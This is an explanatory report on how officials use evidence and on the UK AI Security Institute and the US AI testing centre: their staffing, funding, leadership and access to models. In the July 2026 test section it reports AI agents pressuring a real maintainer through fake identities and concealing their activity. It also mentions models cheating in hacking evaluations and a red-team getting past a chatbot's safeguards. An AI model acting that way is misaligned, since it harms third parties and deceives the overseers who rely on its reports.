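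Officials tend to react more to good news than to bad, which makes them increasingly over-optimistic over time. An official who reads one encouraging study and one equally strong discouraging study ends up more optimistic than before, even though the two cancel out. A briefing can help by explaining what the interval around an estimate implies, such as the chance that a programme does nothing. Including researchers in the discussion may also help, since they started out less confident than the policymakers.

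Larger samples seem to impress officials as well as mayors. Nakajima (2021) asked education officials in American states and districts to choose between hypothetical studies. They preferred larger studies and ones from places like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational studies, in which researchers only watch what happens. An econometrics course is good at correcting this indifference to method, but it could easily neglect local relevance, which the officials were right to care about.

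### Reading data towards a preferred answer

Skilled officials can still be swayed by their own opinions. *Biased Policy Professionals*, by Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, reports experiments on staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development, both of which were partly responsible for promoting evidence-based decisions. The staff showed confirmation bias, accepting evidence more readily when it fitted their existing views, and this bias was driven by ideology. They also reacted differently to the same outcome depending on whether the researchers described it as a loss or a gain. According to On Think Tanks, the study also looked at sunk costs, the temptation to continue a failing project because of the money already spent.

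Confirmation bias can affect how people read a simple table. Suppose that poverty fell in 200 of the 300 towns that raised their minimum wage, and in 80 of the 100 towns that did not. Someone who favours minimum wages may notice that 200 is more than 80 and stop there, while an opponent has a reason to calculate the percentages and find that poverty fell in 67% of the towns that raised the wage and 80% of the others. If a person who misreads these numbers reads them correctly when they describe a skin cream, poor arithmetic did not cause the mistake.

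Lindemann's reading of the Birmingham survey in 1942 may have been a mistake of this kind, though he was a specialist. Hiring specialists therefore does little about confirmation bias, and may add to it if a department recruits people who share a theory. Banuri and colleagues found that some of the biases seemed to weaken when the professionals talked a problem over. A department could have officials with different views examine the data together before anyone writes a recommendation, since a group that already agrees is less likely to benefit from discussion.

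### Why tested ideas go unused

Officials may not act on evidence even when they have skill, information and an open mind. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes in wording or design meant to influence behaviour. Although the cities had commissioned the evidence themselves, on their own residents, they adopted the tested change after only 27% of the trials, or about 20.

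The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted an idea. *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins, 2024) reports that they adopted 25% of the ideas that appeared to have made things worse. The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had altered a letter or message that the city already sent. Cities often kept those changes but usually dropped new messages after the trial. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so cost does not seem to explain it. They attribute the pattern to inertia. A department that sends a tax notice every year will probably reuse the same template, but a new message needs someone to remember it and take it on.

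Experts and practitioners had predicted that the evidence would have more influence than it did. The results suggest that researchers should test changes to a department's existing practices and decide before the trial who will carry out the winning version. They also suggest that advisers should know a department's routines. Career scientists learn these routines, but people on short appointments often do not have time to.

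### What the experiments leave out about new technologies

Most of these experiments concerned social programmes, whose effects researchers can measure by comparing thousands of people who receive a tablet or a letter with others who do not. Advice on a new technology rarely has evidence this strong behind it. When the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the result was compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If ministers overlook confidence intervals as much as the development officials did, they will take the success rate to be 30%, or notice only that the model succeeded.

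Training in causal inference would help officials with part of this, because it teaches them to ask how many attempts there were and whether the test resembled the real world. But the Pakistani course also lowered what officials would pay for correlational data, which may be the best data available when a technology is new. Nobody can randomly give a powerful hacking tool to half the world's companies and wait a few years to see the effects. An official who has learned to discount all evidence except randomised trials could dismiss a warning that deserved attention.

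There is little direct evidence on teaching officials about AI. In 2021 Chen, Mehmood and Naseer registered *Training Policymakers in AI*, a trial that would divide 300 Pakistani deputy ministers into three groups. One group would learn about the benefits of AI for policymaking, another would learn about its dangers, and the third would be taught neither. Comparing the two courses would show how much officials' views depend on who designs their training, which matters when companies and campaigners both offer it. The registry still lists the trial as in development.

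In a newer trial, described in *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, de Silva et al. (2026) plan to give Sri Lankan officials a chatbot that searches government documents and evaluation reports and links its answers to the originals. Half of the officials in the trial will have access from September 2026 to September 2027, and the trial is due to end in January 2028. The team increased the planned sample from 60 officials to 94, but the trial can still detect only fairly large effects. It will measure attitudes by questionnaire and also examine whether the officials' policy documents use more research, which is a more relevant outcome.

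None of these experiments tests the problem that the judge John Singleton faced in 1942, when he had to choose between experts who disagreed. Researchers could study it by giving officials conflicting forecasts from several specialists, along with each one's past record, and seeing whether they trust the most accurate forecaster or the most confident one. If the forecasts were about the next few months, such as when an AI model will first pass a particular test, the researchers could soon check which specialists were right.

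## The UK AI Security Institute

In 2023 British ministers wanted to know what the newest AI models could do, but few people in government could tell them, so the government began hiring AI researchers to test the models. The work started in the Frontier AI Taskforce. That November, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's government launched the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

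In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*, the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

### Hiring without open competition

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 normally requires departments to recruit through fair and open competition. This was a problem for AISI because the researchers it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 AISI took the problem to the Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment.

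Section 12 of the Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The department argued that the team had an urgent goal, had to start work quickly, and needed AI skills unavailable elsewhere in government.

The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", in which it approved a type of job and set conditions for filling it, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI could then hire a small number of people under those conditions. AISI reported regularly to the Commission, which monitored the appointments and later increased the number of exceptions the department could make. The Commission has since extended class approvals to other organisations. It publishes the exceptions it approves at the more senior grades.

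The Commission can check that AISI followed the process, but the quality of the recruits depends on AISI's own tests. AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists the stages for technical jobs. Applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding exercise, and then have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership.

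AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, which helps it recruit abroad. Applicants for other jobs must meet the usual civil service nationality rules, for example by being Commonwealth citizens or having settled status. However, the clearances needed for secret work usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A foreign researcher can therefore test models soon after arriving but may wait years to see intelligence about who might misuse them.

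### Pay at the institute

In 2025 AISI advertised for research leads in the team that tracks progress in AI. The top grade paid £145,000, made up of a base salary of £68,770 and a technical allowance of £76,230. The allowance is part of normal pay, and staff can spend it as they like. AISI's *Expression of Interest* shows that by August 2026 the base had risen and the allowance had fallen by the same amount.

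| Top technical grade | 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base salary | £68,770 | £74,605 |
| Technical allowance | £76,230 | £70,395 |
| Total | £145,000 | £145,000 |
| Allowance as share of total | 53% | 49% |

AISI pays its most senior researchers almost twice their base salary, which is a rough guide to what the civil service would otherwise pay at that grade. At the lowest technical grade advertised in 2026, the allowance raises a base of £39,850 to between £65,000 and £75,000. The advantage is smaller once pensions are included, because the employer contributes 28.97% of the base alone. At the top grade, that is about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the contribution were calculated on the full £145,000 salary.

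AI companies pay far more. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, technical staff at the top companies can easily earn packages of $1 million or more. That is more than five times £145,000, which is roughly $193,000 at about $1.33 to the pound. When AISI advertised for a research director in August 2025, it said it would consider paying more than its usual maximum.

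AISI cannot match the companies' pay, so it offers early access to unreleased models and a chance to influence government. Xander Davies, a Harvard graduate who leads its attacks on models' safeguards, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. But people who accept so much less money may already believe that AI is dangerous. AISI wrote in its 2025 advert that the risks "are not sci-fi, they are urgent". Critics of the donor-funded fellows who work in the US Congress had a similar worry about whom a programme attracts.

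### Staff numbers and departures

The technical team grew quickly at first. AISI reported in February 2024 that it had hired 23 researchers since October, and by May it had more than 30. According to Transformer, it had about 250 staff in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical. An AISI advert from the same month, *Research Director* (2025), mentions a 100-person technical team. The Indian Express article, which first appeared in the New York Times in May 2026, gives "roughly 100 employees". This probably refers to technical staff only, since a fall from 250 would have attracted attention. If so, the technical team roughly tripled in its second year and then levelled off.

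These totals do not show how many people leave each year, but AISI has lost several of its leaders. Its careers page describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Oliver Ilott, the founding director, took a more senior job in the department in 2025, and that Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director. Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026. Other staff have gone to think tanks or moved between AISI and the EU's AI Office.

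Short stays are partly deliberate. Appointments by exception are for a fixed period, and candidates for research director were asked in the 2025 advert to commit to only 12 months. A researcher who leaves after a year takes away knowledge of how the tests work and whom to call in a department, but someone who left an AI company last year knows more about current models than someone who left five years ago. AISI publishes much of its testing software, including the Inspect framework, so new staff do not have to rebuild the tools when colleagues leave. Frequent changes of director are harder to defend, because personal contacts with ministers and company executives are harder to pass on.

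### How good the evaluations are

AISI has published evaluations since May 2024, so outsiders can check much of its work. It was open about the limits of its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Security experts cited the evaluation widely, according to The Indian Express. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* credits the evaluation with balancing claims that the model was marketing hype against claims that it was a major shift.

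In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed the same 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. That difference could easily be luck, because two versions with the same true success rate would show a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time with ten attempts each. The new version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed that attack before.

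The institute has also published weaknesses in its own methods. In July 2026 it reported finding models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so some scores may reflect shortcuts rather than skill. Its researchers have also shown that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured ability, so a low limit can make a model look safer than it is. Cheating can raise a score and a low limit can reduce it, and a minister who sees only the score cannot tell which problem matters more.

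In July 2025, AISI published a report criticising studies of "scheming", in which researchers test whether models deceive the people in charge of them. The report found that many such studies relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and drew exaggerated conclusions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. This gives little support to the fear that AISI would hire only people who exaggerate the dangers of AI, because an organisation looking for alarming results would have had little reason to publish such criticism.

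Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging research on AI safety. This is reassuring, but it provides little evidence about other models, or about what a model might do when its task is to break into a computer.

### The July 2026 test

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that AI agents try to break into. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with internet access and without the developers' safety filters, to measure the most the models could do. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

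An agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, though the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

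AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs, and the institute found no evidence that they caused real harm. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often such actions would happen elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

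The institute blamed part of the incident on its own choices. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and an error in some prompts led agents to treat the task as having no legitimate solution. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough. Nobody monitored the test as it ran. AISI has since said it will justify internet access case by case, monitor tests in real time and check that each task has a proper solution.

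Outside experts disagreed about how serious the mistakes were. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, though he thought it should have had dedicated monitoring from the start. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thought that talk of AI "going rogue" hid the human decisions that made the incident possible. Other testers had made similar errors. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three earlier incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real systems because of a mistake in another organisation's test environment.

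AISI's researchers are its main asset, but running a dangerous test safely also takes people who know how to contain it. Its security team, which found the problem, seems to have had less say over the test's design than the researchers who wanted realistic results. The institute had published guidelines on isolating AI agents. The weakness was an internet connection it had left open on purpose, and the agents did not break out of its isolated machines.

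### What the institute learned afterwards

In its August report, AISI could not say whether the model understood that its targets were real. A model that believes it is in a simulation seems less worrying than one that knowingly attacks a stranger. The question mattered for advice to ministers, who might otherwise have treated the incident as a misunderstanding.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. They gave the model a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether attacking would do harm. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the researchers also edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When asked, it frequently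 said an attack would harm a real person, yet it attacked when allowed to continue.

The model's written reasoning often included the poorly supported conclusion that the people were simulated. The researchers found no cases where it wrongly concluded that a target was real. They therefore advised other testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests that it thinks it is in a test.

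*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own analysis, which replayed the original run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. AISI found similar behaviour in models from several companies, though it was most marked in Mythos 5. AISI's study covered only cyber tests, and the institute warned that a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish what caused its actions. Its advice was careful about uncertainty, even though the test that produced it was badly controlled.

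### Jade Leung and access to the prime minister

The institute works with the intelligence agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, and its job adverts mention "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI and became AISI's chief technology officer in 2024, provided such a line for about a year. She became the prime minister's adviser on AI in August 2025 and kept her post at the institute.

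Under this arrangement, Leung could explain a test result to the prime minister directly and knew what it left out, so the result did not have to pass through a chain of officials who might drop its conditions. But her position also resembled Lindemann's in 1942, since the prime minister relied for technical advice on one scientist who also helped run the organisation that supplied the evidence. An important difference is that AISI publishes many of its findings, so outside experts could challenge the evidence behind her advice, although not what she said in private.

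She also had less time for the institute, and her job covered more than safety. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credits her with an AI agreement with Ukraine and with establishing AI Growth Zones across Britain in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Someone responsible for both promoting AI and warning about it may give more balanced advice, or may find it harder to press warnings.

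Leung left both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which Patrick Vallance chairs, and the government promised to appoint a new adviser to the prime minister. Leung had been able to speak to the prime minister privately. At the end of November AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to him publicly in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

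### Decisions the findings changed

AISI's clearest effect is on the companies whose models it tests. Davies's team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The team reports the faults it finds to the company, which tries to fix them and sends back its results. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that its work with the British and American institutes produced stronger safeguards for widely used products. A company gains from describing itself as cooperative, but it has little reason to invent faults in its own products.

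The effect on ministers is less clear. In April 2026, Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis drew on AISI's findings in a letter to business leaders but recommended only the usual precautions. The published evaluation also came too late to influence Anthropic's decision to keep the model from the public, which the company had announced six days earlier. AISI may have shared results privately before then.

The evaluation did raise Britain's standing abroad. Kendall told reporters that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Others can also use findings in ways their authors did not intend. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, used the institute's criticism of scheming studies to argue that such research was designed to grab headlines.

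In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The July incident probably contributed to the decision, as did attacks and security flaws unrelated to AISI. The institute's budget was already about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, almost nine times the $10 million its American equivalent receives.

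The findings have not led to a law that lets AISI stop a dangerous model. The institute neither approves nor bans models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Antony Declercq, a former AISI official, led the government's work on how to design institutions for regulating AI security, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*. He has since moved to RAND. In October 2026, Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

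### Recruits from the companies it tests

Irving came to AISI from Google DeepMind and Leung from OpenAI, and the institute tests both companies' models. Former employees may still have friends at their old company or hope to go back. Researchers on short contracts have a particular reason to think about their next job, and the companies that AISI tests are among the most likely employers.

The usual defence of hiring from AI companies is that few other people know how these models work, and that the alternative is worse. Sunak said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". AISI's published findings also show little sign of favouritism. It says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and in September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. But bias would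 be easiest to hide in decisions about what to test and what to publish. AISI could keep researchers from working on their former employers' models, but it would then lose the help of the people who know those models best.

After the July incident, AISI said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, conduct an independent review. Outside reviewers with access to unpublished results could answer the question about bias better than AISI can.

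### Dependence on access

AISI's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements with their developers, which could give it a reason to soften its reports. The government also has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. It announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day it renamed the institute. But AISI named both Anthropic and OpenAI when it disclosed the July incident, and it later published further findings about their models.

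AISI's access to models also depended on Washington. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was one of two times within a month that the company declined to submit a model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

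The American request is a better explanation for AISI's lack of access to the model than punishment by Anthropic for the August report, despite the timing, because Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had the model. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

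In October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name them all. He admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would not give AISI access to models that the American government keeps in the United States.

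## The US centre for testing AI models

The White House wanted the American government to test new AI models before Britain's institute did, but the main American testing body was much smaller than Britain's. This centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It has had three names in three years, and it lost two directors in the first seven months of 2026.

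### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Joe Biden, the same month Britain launched its own. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online encyclopedia entry, Elizabeth Kelly became the US institute's first director in February 2024, and more than 280 organisations had joined its consortium by the end of that year. The leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute.

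In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, but also promised that the centre would keep AI systems secure (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In a presentation the following March, NIST (2026) listed five priorities for it. Three concerned the spread of American AI at home, its adoption abroad and competition with China. The other two concerned security, and none of the five mentioned safety.

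Trump started calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By mid-October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mission hardly changed. NIST (2025) had described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI systems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI".

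### Budget and staff

Congress gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts British funding at almost six times the American figure. This second ratio is probably lower because it includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which raised the centre's 2026 funding to about $15 million.

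| Funding for the centre | Amount per year | Share of the British institute's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Regular funding from Congress | $10 million | 11% |
| With the loan, 2026 | $15 million | 17% |
| Proposed in a 2026 House bill | $20 million | 23% |
| What the bill's sponsor thinks it needs | $100 million | 114% |

The shares are based on a British budget of £66 million, or about $88 million. At the $1 million pay packages that leading AI companies offer, the regular $10 million would cover ten researchers and leave nothing for computers or offices.

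Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. If that comparison uses Transformer's 2025 total of about 250 for Britain, the American centre has at most about 80 people. If it uses only British technical staff, the number is nearer 30.

In December 2025 NIST sought outside help for the centre, inviting AI experts to apply for federal jobs, become guest researchers or work with NIST through nonprofits. The White House's AI plan had given the centre seventeen tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. Guest researchers cost the government less but raise the same doubts about independence as other secondees.

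The centre's employees must be US citizens and work in person, in Washington or in San Francisco, where many AI companies are. Britain's institute can hire researchers of almost any nationality. The citizenship rule makes it easier to share secrets with staff, but it excludes the many foreign researchers who work for American AI companies.

### What a 2026 job notice asks for

In 2026 NIST advertised for a "Member of Technical Staff" on the team that assesses frontier models. The recruit would test American and foreign models, track competition between countries, help other teams study cyber, biological and chemical risks, and explain findings to officials. NIST used direct-hire authority for the position.

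Direct hire shortens the middle of the hiring process. NIST does not rank applicants, does not have to give military veterans their usual preference, and sends everyone who meets the minimum requirements to the hiring manager. It can also fill further posts from the same job notice. But recruits must still pass a drug test and be suitable for federal employment, and well-qualified federal employees who have lost their jobs still get priority. Direct hire also does not make the salary more competitive.

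The written requirements barely test knowledge of AI. All applicants need IT experience that shows attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving, which a good help-desk technician would have. The lower of the two grades also requires a year of fairly senior experience that shows an understanding of "machine learning or software engineering". Applicants at this grade must have done AI research or built software, and worked on technical projects in a team. An experienced web developer who has never trained or tested an AI model could therefore qualify. The higher grade requires advanced expertise and leadership, but it also accepts software engineering as an alternative to machine learning.

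Applicants cannot substitute a degree for the required experience. This helps good engineers who never finished university. A doctorate in machine learning does not count by itself, although the research done for it might count as experience. NIST reads only the first two pages of a CV.

The choice therefore depends on the manager. The British institute publishes its hiring stages, which include skills tests and several interviews. The American notice mentions only a review of documents, though managers may well interview and test candidates anyway. Direct hire lets managers who know the field pick the best person quickly, but there is no ranking by anyone else to correct managers who don't.

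The job is also not very secure. NIST can extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition, and it may require a one-year trial period. At the end of the trial the recruit loses the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest".

### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. He left after four days. Mitchell reports that the department thanked him and told the Daily Signal it had decided to move in a different direction. According to the Washington Post, as summarised by MeriTalk, the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

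The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Some officials thought the dispute explained the removal, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. None of these accounts includes a complaint about Burns's work, though he had little time to do any.

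His replacement, Chris Fall, had spent most of his career in government science. He had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the Department of Energy, where he ran the Office of Science, and then spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, but the department had announced him in April as "the next Director" without mentioning a time limit.

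Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became the centre's acting director. He had headed NIST for only three weeks and still had to run the rest of the agency. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November the Associated Press reported that the centre still did not have one.

Researchers can keep testing models without a permanent director, but three months is hardly long enough to build the contacts needed to persuade companies to share models before release.

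### Hiring from the companies being tested

The centre has the same recruitment problem as Britain's institute. Most people who know frontier models well have worked for the companies that build them, so others may doubt their findings about a former employer or its rivals.

Burns's critics could have raised objections unrelated to the Pentagon dispute. A former employee may still own shares in the company, or may have left after a quarrel and be biased against it. Less obviously, they may share the company's assumptions about which dangers are worth testing for.

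NIST's staff must file a financial disclosure form within 30 days of starting and then every year. The form can reveal little about friendships or a hope of being rehired, and outsiders cannot check it because it is confidential.

A director could also stay out of decisions about a former employer. This would have been awkward for Burns, who had worked for two of the most important companies. It also would not have fully solved the problem, because a harsh finding about one company can help its competitors.

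The administration does not seem to have objected to industry experience in general. In July 2026 the centre's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work (making models do what their developers intend) at OpenAI. He was more junior than Burns would have been, but he worked more closely with the tests, where a biased researcher could do more damage unnoticed.

Fall's appointment suggests a compromise in which an experienced official with no ties to the companies runs the organisation and former company researchers do the testing. Such a director can ask who chose the tests and why, but may struggle to judge the answers. Britain's institute has worked roughly this way, with directors from the civil service or intelligence and a chief scientist from Google DeepMind.

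In June 2026 OpenAI called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. The company may want serious scrutiny, or it may prefer testers it knows to security agencies that might delay its releases.

### Gailmard and Patty's model of expertise

Government experts usually earn less than they could elsewhere, and some of what they learn is useful only in government. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) uses a mathematical model to explain why anyone would make the effort to learn it. The model has a legislature and an official, and runs for two periods. The official may be a zealot, who cares about how policy turns out, or a slacker, who cares only about material rewards. The legislature cannot tell which kind it has hired.

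In each period the legislature sets the official's discretion, *D*, and the official chooses a policy *x* between −*D* and *D*. The result is *y* = *x* + *ω*, where *ω* stands for everything the official does not control, such as how fast a technology improves. An official can become an expert, at a cost *c*, and learn *ω* before choosing *x*. Other officials have to guess *ω*.

Suppose *ω* is equally likely to be 4 or −4, the legislature wants a result of 0, and a zealot wants a result of 1. If the official has no discretion, the result misses the legislature's target by 4 every time. An expert zealot with enough discretion can cancel out *ω* and always produce a result of 1, which is biased but misses the legislature's target by only 1.

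The zealot has to decide whether to become an expert. Without expertise, the result also misses the zealot's own target of 1 by 4 on average, so expertise is worth 4 points per period. Suppose becoming an expert uses up 5 points, and staying in government for the second period means giving up 1 point of pay. There is also a one-in-four chance that a replacement would be just as expert and want the same result.

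A zealot who expects to lose the job after one period would give up 5 points to gain 4, so learning is not worthwhile. One who is certain to stay gains another 4 points in the second period, minus 1 for the lost pay and 1 because a replacement might have done the work equally well. The total gain is then 6, which is more than the 5 points given up, so learning is worthwhile. If the chance of being allowed to stay is *p*, the total gain is 4 + 2*p*, and learning is worthwhile only when *p* is more than one half.

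Discretion matters as much as security. If the official has so little of it that expertise is worth only 2 points per period, the total gain is at most 2.5, and nobody will learn even if the job is completely secure. (These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the condition in the model.)

In the model, slackers never become experts because they do not care about the result. That leaves two possible outcomes. Either nobody becomes an expert and everyone leaves after the first period, or only zealots become experts and try to stay. Neither outcome produces the neutral experts that civil service reformers had imagined, who would carry out whatever the legislature wanted. The outcome without experts is more likely when jobs are insecure, pay is low, and politicians and officials disagree widely.

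### How well the model fits the centre

The centre seems to contradict the model. Its jobs are insecure and its staff have had little control over policy, but Transformer reports that its technical talent is widely regarded as some of the strongest in Washington.

Gailmard and Patty can explain this, because their model applies to knowledge that is worth more inside a particular government job than outside it. People learn portable skills anyway, since other employers will pay for them. Machine learning is highly portable, and researchers can arrive at the centre already knowing it. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), who modelled wages and promotion in public agencies, likewise conclude that the right personnel policies are quite different when expertise is valuable in the private sector.

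But testers also need knowledge that few companies would pay for. They have to learn which official decides what, how to explain an uncertain result to a minister or a cabinet secretary, and which weaknesses intelligence agencies worry about. The model predicts trouble here, and some evidence fits. The centre has lost staff as well as directors, according to the Associated Press. It had only a minor part in the June 2026 decision to restrict two Anthropic models. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses and the American centre with none.

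Each of these facts has other possible explanations. Staff may leave for higher pay, and the centre may have passed its findings to the companies or to security agencies privately. OpenAI credited both institutes in 2025 with helping it strengthen its safeguards. The British institute also hires people for short periods, but its findings are much better known, so short contracts alone cannot explain the difference. Britain gives its testers more money and more freedom to publish.

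The model seems to describe the White House's behaviour fairly well, with the president in the legislature's place. Politicians who think their officials' goals differ greatly from their own will give those officials little discretion, however competent they are. An administration that distrusted a new director because of his old employer was unlikely to let his staff influence which AI models companies could sell.

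Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science official, told a House committee in July 2026 that the centre should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning short spells in government, and that this required more resources. This could work well for skills that transfer between jobs, but the centre would lose job-specific knowledge every few years unless some people stayed.

### The halt in publication

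In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The Wall Street Journal reported that the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and that the halt was to last while the government carried out an executive order Trump had signed the week before. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to count for more in the evaluation of models. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

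In May, before the halt, the centre publicised agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI, but the White House had the announcement taken down. After the halt, the centre went on testing models and advising other agencies in private.

American officials had a plausible reason for caution, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But they could have asked for results to be published without the dangerous details, as the British institute has done for similar models.

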